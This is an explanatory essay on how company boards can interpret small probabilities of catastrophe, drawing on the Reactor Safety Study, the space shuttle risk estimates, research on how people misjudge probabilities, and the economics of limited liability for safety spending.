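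The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) in October 1975. The study estimated that severe core damage would occur about once in every 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Apostolakis (2003), in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, recalls that this was much more often than nuclear engineers had assumed, but that the study also found that core damage would not always be a catastrophe for the public. In a more optimistic press release, the NRC claimed that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities.

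In response to criticism of the study, the NRC appointed seven reviewers in 1977, led by the physicist Harold Lewis. Some had criticised the study and others had defended it. Their sharpest criticism concerned failures with a shared cause. Operators stop a reactor by inserting control rods, and the study needed the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail to go in. Its figures imply that a single rod fails on about one occasion in 10,000. If the failures were independent, all three would fail on one occasion in a trillion. If a failure of one rod had a 1% chance of involving all three, they would all fail on one occasion in a million.

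The study multiplied these two figures and took the square root, which gave one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". The one-in-a-trillion figure was absurdly low, and this method gave it as much weight as the other figure. An ordinary average of the two would have been about 1 in 2 million, 500 times the study's answer. The reviewers preferred to give a range in such cases rather than a single number.

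They also doubted that the study had found all the important paths. In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, started by a worker using a candle to look for air leaks, disabled several safety systems that engineers had considered separate. At the worst point, the crew had lost control of all 11 relief valves and had only one source of cooling water, a pump meant for another purpose. The crew repaired the valves in time. The Reactor Safety Study, published seven months later, did not present fire as an important way for an accident to start.

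The study did analyse Browns Ferry in an appendix, and put the chance that the fire would have led to a meltdown at 1 in 300. Part of that calculation treated when the last four valves failed as random, although they failed because their shared air supply ran out. Lewis and colleagues compared this to predicting how far a car will go on a tank of fuel. If the car went 250 miles on one full tank, the same formula would give it a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next tank.

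The reviewers could not say whether the study's meltdown figure was too high or too low, since it contained errors in both directions. The analysts had deliberately made some cautious assumptions and had not allowed for the kind of improvisation that saved Browns Ferry. But the reviewers were certain that the study had understated its margin of error, which it gave as a factor of five. Industry analysts disputed some of this. A report from the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, accepted that the margin might be too narrow but not that it was necessarily "greatly" so. The report is cited in *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper comparing the study with operating experience. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* found the margin too small by a factor of 13, but argued that the central figure was most likely 12 times too high.

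On the lognormal curve the study used, a wider margin of error raises the average even if the median stays the same. The study reported medians, which some readers mistook for averages. If there is a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of five of the median, the average is about 1.6 times the median. If that factor should have been 30, the average is about 8.5 times the median. A board that wants to multiply the probability of an accident by its cost needs the average, so it should ask whether it has a median or an average.

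In January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement accepting the review. The commission no longer considered the study's figure for overall accident risk reliable, and it withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Staff could still use the estimates to compare designs or rank accident paths if they took the criticisms into account, but they could not use them as the principal basis for any regulatory decision.

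Lewis and colleagues had also complained that the NRC was neglecting the study's more useful results. The study had found that routine disturbances, small coolant leaks and human error contributed a good deal to the risk, but the agency's research and enforcement did not reflect this. In March 1979, a routine disturbance at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania left a relief valve stuck open. Coolant escaped, the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The study's total was in disrepute by then, but the study had identified these kinds of failure as important sources of risk.

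### Counting the meltdowns

A month before the Three Mile Island accident, Hendrie told a House subcommittee that licensed commercial reactors had run for about 440 reactor-years (*Testimony of Chairman Joseph M. Hendrie*, 1979). An observer in April 1979 would therefore have estimated the American rate of core meltdowns at 1 per 440 reactor-years. The United States has had roughly 100 reactors running for most of the time since, without another meltdown, so the same calculation now gives about 1 per 5,000 reactor-years.

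Worldwide, commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. The rate depends on what one counts:

| What counts | Number | Approximate rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents that melted much of a core (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima) | 3 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Reactors whose cores melted in those accidents | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Accidents that also released large amounts of radioactivity (Chernobyl, Fukushima) | 2 | 1 in 10,000 |
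| The first row plus partial melting at Fermi 1 (1966) and Saint-Laurent (1969 and 1980) | 6 | 1 in 3,300 |

Three reactors melted at Fukushima after a tsunami knocked out their backup power. Counting them separately gives the right average number of lost reactors, but they are not three independent pieces of evidence. The other disputes are about whether past accidents are relevant to the reactors being assessed. Chernobyl had a Soviet design that no Western company used, and the Reactor Safety Study had considered only American reactors, examining two in detail and extending the results to 98 more. Fermi 1 and the Saint-Laurent reactors were also of different types. Defenders of today's plants add that owners have fixed many of the faults that earlier accidents exposed, so the old rate may be too high for these plants.

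Which accidents to count depends on who will use the figure. Three Mile Island released little radioactivity, so people who live near a plant might leave it out. The owner's directors would include it, because the company lost a reactor after three months of commercial service.

The three main accidents fit the more frequent end of the study's range fairly well. At 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, we would expect two accidents worldwide by now, and the chance of three or more is about 32%. At 1 in 100,000, that chance is only about 0.1%. Science Applications' view that the study was 12 times too pessimistic fits less well. Even applied to the 1 in 10,000 rate, it implies only a 4% chance of any meltdown in 5,000 American reactor-years. The record therefore supports a figure that seemed alarmingly high in 1975, though three accidents are too few to determine the rate within a factor of two.

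The range makes a large difference to a board. A company that runs ten reactors for 40 years has about a 6% chance of at least one core meltdown if the annual chance per reactor is 1 in 6,700, and about a 0.4% chance if it is 1 in 100,000.

### The shuttle estimates

Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a vehicle. By the method used for the insurer's clean years, that record was consistent with any risk up to about 12% a flight, so it could not settle a disagreement within NASA about the risk. The physicist Richard Feynman described the disagreement in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the report of the presidential commission on the accident. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The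 managers' figure meant that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

Feynman checked NASA's figure for the shuttle against the record of solid-fuel rockets. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights, 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. Leaving out early design errors, he thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature rockets, and perhaps slightly below 1 in 100 with special care. The shuttle had two of these rockets, which roughly doubled the chance that one would fail. NASA replied that the earlier rockets carried no people, and that with a crew on board the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

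The division between engineers and managers was less clear for the main engines. Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. Management again said 1 in 100,000. Feynman based his estimate on 250,000 seconds of running time, about 500 missions' worth, which had included 16 serious failures, only three of them in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would include at least one more unexpected fault, so he would not put the risk from unknown faults alone below 1 in 500 per mission.

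Feynman was most critical of how NASA treated warnings. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the solid rockets, in one case to a third of the depth at which a test seal failed. Officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not expected the seals to erode at all, so any erosion meant that nobody fully understood them. A formula that NASA had fitted to the erosion did not help much, because the damage was sometimes twice what it predicted.

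The managers did not derive their figure of 1 in 100,000 by adding up failure paths, so it is evidence of what organisations do with probabilities but little evidence about probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts did add up the shuttle's failure paths in an early study that Apostolakis cites, and they were 90% confident that the chance of losing a vehicle was between 1 in 230 and 1 in 76 flights. The shuttle retired in 2011 after two losses in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. That is just outside the range, but with only two losses the difference could easily be chance. A company's directors usually hear the managers' estimate, and they could ask for the engineers' as well.

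### Weak points and doubtful totals

George Apostolakis, a nuclear engineer at MIT who sat on the NRC's safety advisory committee, thinks critics pay too much attention to the total probability. He says engineers carry out these assessments to find out how a system can fail and which failures matter most. He points out that traditional safety analysis also relies on probabilities but leaves them unstated, as when engineers add a spare pump or a thicker wall without knowing how much safer it makes the plant.

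His examples are fairly convincing. Shuttle engineers had identified 313 ways the craft's hydraulic power units could fail and marked 106 as critical. A probabilistic assessment showed that 20 of the 313 accounted for 99% of the risk of losing the crew or vehicle, and two of those 20 were not on the critical list. At an incinerator for chemical weapons in Tooele, Utah, analysts found during construction that vapour could build up and ignite in an airlock on the furnace. This was the largest danger to the workers, and the builders added a vent.

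The ranking of the paths can be roughly right even when the total is badly wrong. If every component fails three times as often as the analysts assumed, many of the paths will still be in much the same order. The ranking is less reliable when the analysts have misjudged one kind of failure more than the others. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, complained in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (2000) that the assessments treated plant workers as far less likely to make mistakes than operating experience showed. If so, a company that followed the rankings would spend money on pumps and valves that it should spend on training.

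Apostolakis accepts that these assessments have several gaps. They deal poorly with cases in which a crew makes an accident worse by doing the wrong thing, with software faults, and with design errors in equipment that has to work only during an accident. They do not model the effect of a company's safety culture on its staff, and he doubts that they will for a very long time. He wants independent experts to review every assessment before anyone relies on it. Rob Alexander of the University of York and his co-authors reply that telling a good assessment from a bad one is itself a "black art". Lewis and colleagues found that the Reactor Safety Study was so hard to follow that outside experts struggled to review it, which gives that reply some support.

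The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses risk figures but does not base its decisions on them alone. It describes its approach as a combination of numerical probabilities and engineering judgement. In a 1995 policy statement, it called for more use of probabilistic assessment to complement its traditional requirements, and for keeping defence in depth, the practice of providing several layers of protection in case one fails. Apostolakis calls this approach "risk-informed" as opposed to "risk-based". Guidance in 1998 gave plant owners a formal way to use risk figures to argue that the agency should relax a particular requirement.

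For a board, this might mean keeping the third generator even if a calculation shows that two are enough, because the calculation could be wrong about the basement. Apostolakis acknowledges that no formal method exists for combining the two kinds of evidence and that the process relies on the judgement of decision-makers, so directors have no formula for how much weight to give the figure.

### Correcting for a flawed argument

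Apostolakis remarks that experienced analysts become more suspicious as the reported probabilities get lower. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn this suspicion into a formula. A report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million gives the chance on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means "the argument is sound", the probability that a decision-maker needs is

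P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The bar means "given", so P(X|A) is the chance of disaster given that the argument is sound, which is the figure in the report. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1% chance of disaster if it does. The first term is 0.000001 × 0.999, or about one in a million. The second is 0.01 × 0.001, or ten in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, eleven times the reported figure. If the disaster happened, the odds would be about ten to one that the argument was flawed.

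The correction matters mainly when the claimed probability is very small. For the hurricane insurer's 1 in 200, a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw raises the figure only from 0.5% to 0.6%, even if a flaw would mean certain ruin. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk on whether particle colliders could cause a catastrophe, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The first term is then effectively zero, and changing the claim from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻²⁰ would make no practical difference to the corrected figure.

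Ord and colleagues argue that uncertainty about an argument is more likely to raise an estimate of one in a million than to lower it, because almost any other value is higher. The objection that uncertainty could just as well lower the probability would hold for an estimate of 50%. They also consider the possibility that their own argument is wrong. If a report claims a probability of one in a billion and they would correct it to one in a million, a reader who gives their correction only a 10% chance of being right should still arrive at about one in 10 million.

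No report gives the two numbers that the formula requires. To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues look at how often scientists make mistakes. Journals retract few papers, but one model of biomedical publishing suggests that they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff make errors in 1% to 2% of drug doses. These rates show that 1 in 1,000 is not an unreasonably high guess, but they come from medicine, and many errors in a risk assessment would hardly change its result.

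Taking the argument apart might give a better estimate. Ord and colleagues separate the background theory, the model that applies it to the case, and the calculation. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. In a safety analysis for the collider at Brookhaven, New York, the claimed risk of below 2 in a billion a year rested on about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

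The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is harder still to estimate, and Ord and colleagues concede that "we really have very little idea" of it for colliders. The Brookhaven analysis did contain a flaw, which two other researchers found after the collider had run for five years. It had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although nobody would be here to observe anything else. Those researchers corrected the flaw and got a lower estimate of the risk, below one in a trillion a year, which shows that an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion.

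The table shows how much the two inputs matter for a claim of one in a million. The entries are corrected probabilities, also in a million:

| Chance that the argument is flawed | 0.1% risk if flawed | 1% risk if flawed | 10% risk if flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 | 2 | 11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 11 | 101 |
| 1 in 100 | 11 | 101 | 1,001 |

All nine pairs of inputs are reasonable guesses, and the results differ by a factor of about 900. The Reactor Safety Study faced the same difficulty. Its method for shared causes began with a formula of this kind, which averages several models, weighting each by how likely it is to be right. Lewis and colleagues did not object to that step, but the one-in-a-billion figure for the control rods came from the weights.

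A director can sometimes use historical records to estimate the risk if an assessment is flawed. Reactors in general, for example, have melted down about once in 6,700 reactor-years. If that is the risk when a reactor's assessment is flawed, a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw raises a claimed risk of one in a million only to about 1.15 in a million. A 1-in-10 chance, which may be more realistic for a model with thousands of assumptions, raises it to about 16 in a million. An untried technology has no such record, so the estimate of the risk if the assessment is flawed is a judgement with little evidence behind it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that decision-makers often have to use rough expert judgements of this kind, as they did before the Challenger launch, because doing nothing is also a choice.

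A board can do more about the chance that the calculation is flawed than about the risk of catastrophe if it is. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculation and looking for a different argument for the same conclusion. They also suggest setting up two teams to criticise each other's work, one trying to assess the risk objectively and the other trying to demonstrate a danger. As with the generators, a second argument helps only to the extent that it can fail separately from the first. If the second team takes its failure rates from the first team's database, one wrong entry can mislead both teams.

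## Presenting a small probability so that directors can use it

Suppose a board paper gives the chance of a major toxic release at one of a chemical company's plants as "annual probability 0.00001". The company's engineers calculated the figure, and other engineers repeated the work. A director who trusts the engineers still has to decide whether that is a lot. Psychologists have studied how people respond to figures like this for decades, and in many of their experiments people reacted in much the same way to risks that differed by a factor of ten or more.

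### Why 1 in 100,000 looks like 1 in 10 million

In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told members of the public how likely a serious accident was at a chemical plant, showing each person only one probability. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes the results in *Probability Neglect* (2002). On average, people would pay the same insurance premium whether the risk was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. People also offered about the same premium for risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000. An insurer that charged for the expected loss would set the highest premium in each set at about 100 times the lowest.

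The researchers also tested whether people could tell a safer plant from a more dangerous one when given comparisons with other risks, such as dying in a car accident. They concluded that people needed fairly rich context to do so, in particular comparison scenarios that came from different points on the probability scale and evoked people's own feelings about risk.

They explain this with the psychologist Christopher Hsee's concept of "evaluability", which is how easily someone can judge a figure without another to compare it with. Most adults can judge a man's height of 6 feet 6 inches because they know how tall men usually are. Few people outside the jewellery trade can say whether a 0.7-carat diamond is large, and hardly anyone can judge a probability of one in a million. Sunstein notes that risks of 4 in 100,000 and 7 in 100,000 both seem "small".

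Showing people two figures together helps less than one might expect. Sunstein cites a survey in which over 40% of respondents would pay the same amount for a reduction in their risk of death even when its size varied widely. In a later study, people would pay only 20% more to cut a risk of serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000. They could see which reduction was larger, but not how much more it should be worth to them. The payments were hypothetical, and Sunstein suggests people may be more sensitive to the difference in real markets.

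### Choosing between two small chances of ruin

A board often has to choose between options that each carry some small chance of disaster. In *Human decision making in black swan situations*, Perfors and Van Dam (2018) gave about 500 Americans between 3,000 and 7,000 points each, worth 10 cents per thousand, and asked them to choose between two gambles. For half of them, one gamble was safe and the other paid more but had roughly a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing everything. Slightly more than half of this group chose the safe one. For the other half, the safer gamble had a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing everything, and the riskier one had 15 times that chance. Most of this group chose the riskier gamble. They seem to have treated the two dangers as equal and compared only the gains.

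The riskier gamble paid more on average for anyone who started with fewer than 5,000 points, so choosing it was not always a mistake. But people with 7,000 points to lose made much the same choices as people with 3,000. Perfors and Van Dam then repeated the experiment with new participants and chances of ruin about ten times higher, which made the riskier gamble clearly worse for everyone. A small majority still chose the riskier gamble when both gambles could ruin them. Nobody started with more than 70 cents at risk, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people behave when the loss would be a real catastrophe.

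The hurricane insurer's board could make the same error. If directors compare Plan A with Plan B, and the paper describes the chance of ruin under each as "remote", they may pick the more profitable plan. They might take the danger more seriously if the paper also included the option of selling no hurricane cover.

### Overpaying for a remote risk, or ignoring it

People tend to focus on how bad a frightening outcome would be and give little thought to how likely it is, which Sunstein calls probability neglect. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) describes an experiment in which people said how much they would pay to avoid a short, painful electric shock. The median was $7 for a 1% chance of the shock and $10 for a 99% chance. For a $20 penalty, which is less frightening, the medians were $1 and $18. Someone who would pay $10 to avoid an almost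 certain shock should pay about 10 cents to avoid a 1% chance of one.

Sunstein and Zeckhauser also asked law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When they called it only "cancer", the median was $100 for a risk of 1 in 100,000 and $25 for 1 in a million. When they described the cancer as gruesome and intensely painful, the median was $100 for the larger risk and $200 for the smaller one. The higher median for the smaller risk was probably due to chance, since some groups had as few as 13 people. But the medians were the same at two law schools, and with the gruesome description neither school's students offered more for the larger risk.

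Sunstein and Zeckhauser conclude that people overreact to remote but dreadful dangers. Their results show that people are insensitive to probability, but not which payment is wrong. A student who offers $100 to remove either a larger or a smaller risk may be paying too much for the smaller one or too little for the larger one.

Other people ignore remote risks altogether. In insurance experiments that Sunstein cites, people treated a probability below some threshold as zero and offered little or nothing for cover, but above the threshold they offered far more than the expected loss. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) also found that many people would pay nothing, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the researchers gave only a vague probability, raising it by a factor of 1,000 had almost no effect on the offers.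 People's worry affected their offers much more than how likely they thought the loss was.

The same figure in a board paper could therefore leave some directors unconcerned and make others want to close the plant. Reassuring the worried directors may not work. Sunstein and Zeckhauser cite a study in which discussing a remote risk made people more concerned, even when the discussion consisted mostly of trustworthy assurances that harm was extremely unlikely. Their explanation is that talking about a disaster helps people picture it.

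### A number on the page and years without an accident

People generally give a rare event too much weight when they read its probability, and too little when they learn about it from experience. Perfors and Van Dam, who summarise this research, give motorcycling as an example. About 1 in 10,000 motorcyclists dies in an accident, so most people never know one who did, and would judge from their own experience that the risk is zero. The few who do know one are likely to think the risk is much higher than it is. Directors may be divided in the same way if only one of them has worked for a company that had a toxic release.

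Boards usually receive both a probability from the engineers and a long series of reports in which nothing has gone wrong. In *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries*, Yechiam, Rakow and Newell (2015) tested a similar combination on 89 students, who each made 200 choices from a grid with a safe area and a risky one. A choice in the safe area usually cost 2 pence. One in the risky area usually cost a penny but had a 0.5% chance of costing 200 pence, so the two areas cost almost the same on average. The screen displayed these probabilities throughout.

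Students who also received regular summaries of the results from all 130 cells in each area chose the risky area 34% more often than students who saw only their own results. Nearly half of the summaries should have included at least one large loss, so they did not hide these losses. Yechiam and colleagues think people judge an option by how often it does better, and the risky area did better 199 times out of 200. When the researchers replaced the rare large loss with a frequent small one, the summaries made almost no difference.

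A safety report that lists 130 sites, nearly all without an incident, could have a similar effect on directors, even with the engineers' probability at the top of the page. Reports of near misses might counteract this effect, unless managers present each one as proof that the safeguards worked, as NASA did with the shuttle's eroded seals.

### Whether executives do the same

Directors differ from the students and online volunteers in these studies. They can ask the engineers what a figure means, argue about it and come back to it at the next meeting, and they have far more at stake. In *High Stakes Decision Making*, a review of this research, Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues (2001) expect most of the lessons about individuals to apply to companies too, but they acknowledge that researchers know surprisingly little about how groups and firms make such decisions.

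In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987), James March and Zur Shapira concluded that managers are quite insensitive to estimates of probability, and that their decisions depend heavily on whether they are focused on a performance target. The 2001 review describes an experiment on hypothetical managerial decisions in which only 22% of participants asked for any probabilities. When the experimenters gave another group precise probabilities, fewer than 20% of them mentioned probability when explaining their thinking.

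Howard Kunreuther worked on both the chemical-plant experiments and the review. He and Michael Useem, his colleague at the Wharton business school, later interviewed executives at large American companies in the S&P 500 index. *A Framework for Risk Management of Extreme Events* (Kunreuther, 2012) presents some early results. A financial company's chief risk officer said that anyone who relied on there being only a 0.001% chance of a spike in the gold market was "doomed, because you know that's going to happen". That is the same probability as the chemical plant's 0.00001. A safety executive at an energy company also said that unlikely disasters "will happen" and that people have to plan for them.

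Kunreuther hypothesized that companies take too much comfort from a catastrophe's low probability before it happens. The two executives, speaking after the 2008 financial crisis, seem to have done the opposite and treated unlikely events as certain. They may be partly right, because a company exposed to hundreds of rare shocks can expect to suffer one of them eventually. But Kunreuther chose the quotations to illustrate his hypotheses before he had finished the interviews, and many of them came from risk managers rather than directors. The quotations illustrate how executives talk, but they don't show how often executives misjudge a risk.

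Insurers price risk for a living, yet according to Kunreuther they charged nothing for terrorism cover before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and afterwards most refused to sell it. The refusal may have been sensible, since insurers had just learned that they could not estimate the risk. Providing the cover for free is harder to defend, because terrorists had already bombed the World Trade Center in 1993.

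### Rewriting "annual probability 0.00001"

The chemical company can give its directors much more to work with. Suppose it has 20 similar plants and expects to run them for 25 years. At each plant, the pressure rises dangerously about once in ten years, and two relief systems each fail one time in 100. The engineers' 0.00001 assumes that the two systems fail independently. If they can fail together, as the reactor's generators could, and one failure in ten disables both, the probability is about 0.0001, ten times higher. With these invented figures, the board paper might read:

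> An accident at one of our plants could release enough gas to kill people living nearby. We estimate that the chance of at least one such release across our 20 plants in the next 25 years is between 1 in 200 and 1 in 20. If 100,000 plants like ours ran for a year, we would expect between one and ten releases. For comparison, nuclear reactors have had about 15 core-melt accidents per 100,000 years of operation, and about 12 in every 100,000 Americans die on the roads each year. Our lower figure assumes that the two relief systems at a plant never fail for the same reason, and our higher figure assumes that one failure in ten disables both.

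Stating the risk over a longer period should make directors take it more seriously. According to the 2001 review, managers are far more likely to take an earthquake risk seriously when told that a plant has a 1-in-4 chance of an earthquake over 25 years (more exactly, 22%) than when told that it has a 1-in-100 chance each year. The review also reports that people are more willing to wear seat belts when told that they have a one-in-three chance of a serious accident over 50 years of driving, rather than a 0.00001 chance on each trip. But a writer can make almost any risk look large by including more plants and more years. Directors who see the risk over 25 years should therefore also see what the safeguards would cost over the same period. They should also ask whether the plants will become more dangerous as they age, which the calculation doesn't account for.

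A frequency, such as one plant in 100,000, is easier to picture than a decimal, but it can exaggerate the danger because people picture the one plant that leaks and not the 99,999 that don't. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors took the possibility of a coincidental DNA match more seriously when they could easily imagine other people who would match. LitCharts' study guide to Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* recounts his example of bombings on Israeli buses, which killed 236 people between 2001 and 2004. The public avoided buses as much as possible, although 1.3 million people rode them every day. On an average day, the bombings killed fewer than one passenger in 5 million. The format can also change the estimates people give, as it does when researchers ask about the chance of human extinction from AI.

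The comparisons give directors a scale, but the company chooses them. Both comparisons in the rewritten paper are more common than the release, which makes the release look unlikely. The same release would look alarmingly likely next to death by lightning, which kills fewer than 1 in 10 million Americans a year. Comparisons with lesser harms mislead even more. The psychologist Craig Fox puts an average American's chance of being injured by clothing at about 1 in 3,000 a year, and almost any industrial disaster would look remote beside that.

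Road deaths are familiar, but each one is a single death, while a gas release could kill hundreds of people who never agreed to the risk. *Appendix B Tables List*, a collection of risk statistics on consultant Peter Sandman's website, warns that it is seldom appropriate to compare a chemical plant with voluntary choices, such as smoking or driving without a seat belt. It also advises finding the original source of any figure. Its figure for American road deaths, 240 per million people a year, is about twice the current rate. A meltdown is more similar to a gas release, but that comparison is based on three accidents in another industry.

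Directors can see from the range that the original figure was the most favourable one. In the insurance experiments by Schade and colleagues, fewer people refused to pay anything when the probability was vague, and the others offered more. So a range might make a board more willing to spend money on safety, though directors may hardly notice whether it is narrow or wide. They can also quote whichever end supports the decision they want, 1 in 200 for doing nothing or 1 in 20 for acting. The probability could be even higher than 1 in 20, because the two relief systems might share a cause of failure more often than one time in ten.

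Stating the main assumption lets directors investigate, without any statistics, what the two relief systems have in common. But naming causes can also distort their judgement. Fox reports that people think an event is more likely, and will pay more to protect against it, when someone splits it into named scenarios. A paper that lists six ways for gas to escape might therefore alarm a board more than one that lists two, even if both give the same total probability.

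The company could use one format for every serious risk, with the same period, the same two comparisons and the same number of named causes, so that a manager would find it harder to make a favoured project look safe by changing the format. Each paper should give the probability range for every option the board is considering, including a relief system of a different design. It should also state how many times more likely a release is under one option than under another, because directors who see only "very unlikely" next to each may choose on profit alone.

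## Turning the probability into a decision

Directors who understand a probability still have to decide how much to spend on reducing it. The standard method is to multiply the probability by the size of the loss to get the expected loss, then compare a safeguard's price with the expected loss it would prevent. The legal economist Shavell (2000), in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, calls a precaution "cost-justified" when it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends the same kind of analysis for judging how much society wants to spend on preventing deaths, though it also asks officials to find out what worries the public.

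### One safeguard and two answers

Suppose a company runs a plant that has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a disaster costing the public $200 billion. The company has $10 billion of equity, the value of its shareholders' stake. Its engineers propose a safeguard that would cost $5 million a year and halve the probability.

The public's expected loss is $200 billion divided by 10,000, or $20 million a year. The safeguard would cut it to $10 million, so society would gain $10 million a year for $5 million. The shareholders can lose no more than their $10 billion, so their expected loss is $1 million a year. The safeguard is worth $0.5 million a year to them, a tenth of what it costs.

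The same figures give a break-even probability, above which the safeguard is worth its cost. It equals *C*/(*rL*), where *C* is the safeguard's annual cost, *r* is the fraction by which it cuts the probability, and *L* is the loss.

| | Society | Shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in a disaster | $200 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected loss now | $20 million a year | $1 million a year |
| Gain from the safeguard | $10 million a year | $0.5 million a year |
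| Cost of the safeguard | $5 million a year | $5 million a year |
| Break-even probability | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

### How exact the probability has to be

A board that wants to do what is best for society needs to know only whether the probability is above 1 in 20,000. If the engineers' estimates run from 1 in 15,000 to 1 in 2,000, the safeguard is worth buying for society whichever engineer is right, but it is a bad investment for the shareholders because every estimate is below 1 in 1,000. Another year of analysis might narrow the range, but it would not help the directors decide, because they would still have to settle whose losses count.

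The vote is harder when the estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the true probability is 1 in 100,000 and a 20% chance that it is 1 in 2,000. At 1 in 100,000, the safeguard prevents $1 million of expected harm a year, which is $4 million less than it costs. At 1 in 2,000, it prevents $50 million, which is $45 million more than it costs. The average net benefit to society is $5.8 million a year, so the safeguard is worth buying even though it probably costs more than the harm it prevents. The probability to compare with the break-even point is the weighted average of the possible values, here about 1 in 9,300, rather than the most likely value.

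Directors should question the safeguard's effect as closely as the probability. If it shares a weakness with the equipment already in place, it might reduce the danger by a tenth instead of a half. Society's break-even probability would then rise to 1 in 4,000, so at a probability of 1 in 10,000 the safeguard would no longer be worth $5 million a year.

The loss is also partly a judgement, because someone has to put a price on deaths. In 2001 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, valued each death prevented at about £1 million, a figure it took from the appraisal of road schemes. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* says the figure values a reduction in risk, not the life of any actual person, and that higher values suit risks people particularly dread. If a higher value doubles the loss, the break-even probability halves.

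### Why shareholders can neglect a disaster

The twentyfold gap between the two break-even points comes from limited liability. Shavell (1986) argues in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that people treat any liability above their assets as if it were equal to their assets. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will take the same care as if the harm were $30,000. Shavell's business example is an electric utility with $100 million of assets that is planning a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of losses. The utility might build the plant when it should not, and then spend too little on safety. Dari-Mattiacci (2004) puts companies whose liability is limited by statute in the same category. In the United States, for example, the Price-Anderson Act caps what the whole nuclear industry must pay for one accident at roughly $16 billion.

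A worse disaster does not make the safeguard any more attractive to shareholders. If the harm were $2 trillion instead of $200 billion, society would gain $100 million a year from the safeguard, and the break-even probability for society would fall to 1 in 200,000. The shareholders would still gain $0.5 million a year, because the most they could lose would still be $10 billion.

The directors could have an accurate probability, understand it, correctly conclude that the safeguard is a poor use of the shareholders' money, and turn it down. In practice they might buy it anyway, because they live near the plant or because a disaster would end their careers. Some shareholders might also want it, if they own shares in other companies that the disaster would damage, but society cannot rely on directors or shareholders having these motives.

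Economists have found conditions under which a company in this position would spend too much on safety. If a disaster bankrupted the company, it would have lost the money it spent on precautions anyway, so precautions cost shareholders slightly less than they appear to. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* argues that this can lead to overspending only when precautions make an accident less likely, and never when they only make it less severe. The saving is tiny when a disaster is unlikely. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, it takes about $500 a year off the cost of the $5 million safeguard. The probability would have to be above roughly 95% before these shareholders wanted more safety than society does.

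### Making the company count the public's loss

One of the remedies Shavell considers is to make a company liable only if it was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care. In the example, if a court would accept the safeguard as reasonable care, buying it frees the shareholders from all of their $1 million expected liability instead of half. Their break-even probability falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, which is still five times the actual probability.

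Another remedy is to require more capital. With equity of $100 billion, shareholders would gain $5 million a year from the safeguard, just enough to break even. Few companies have that much equity. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such rules can keep out companies that ought to be in the business. A company might easily be able to pay the $10 million a year of expected harm that remains with the safeguard, yet have far less than $100 billion in equity.

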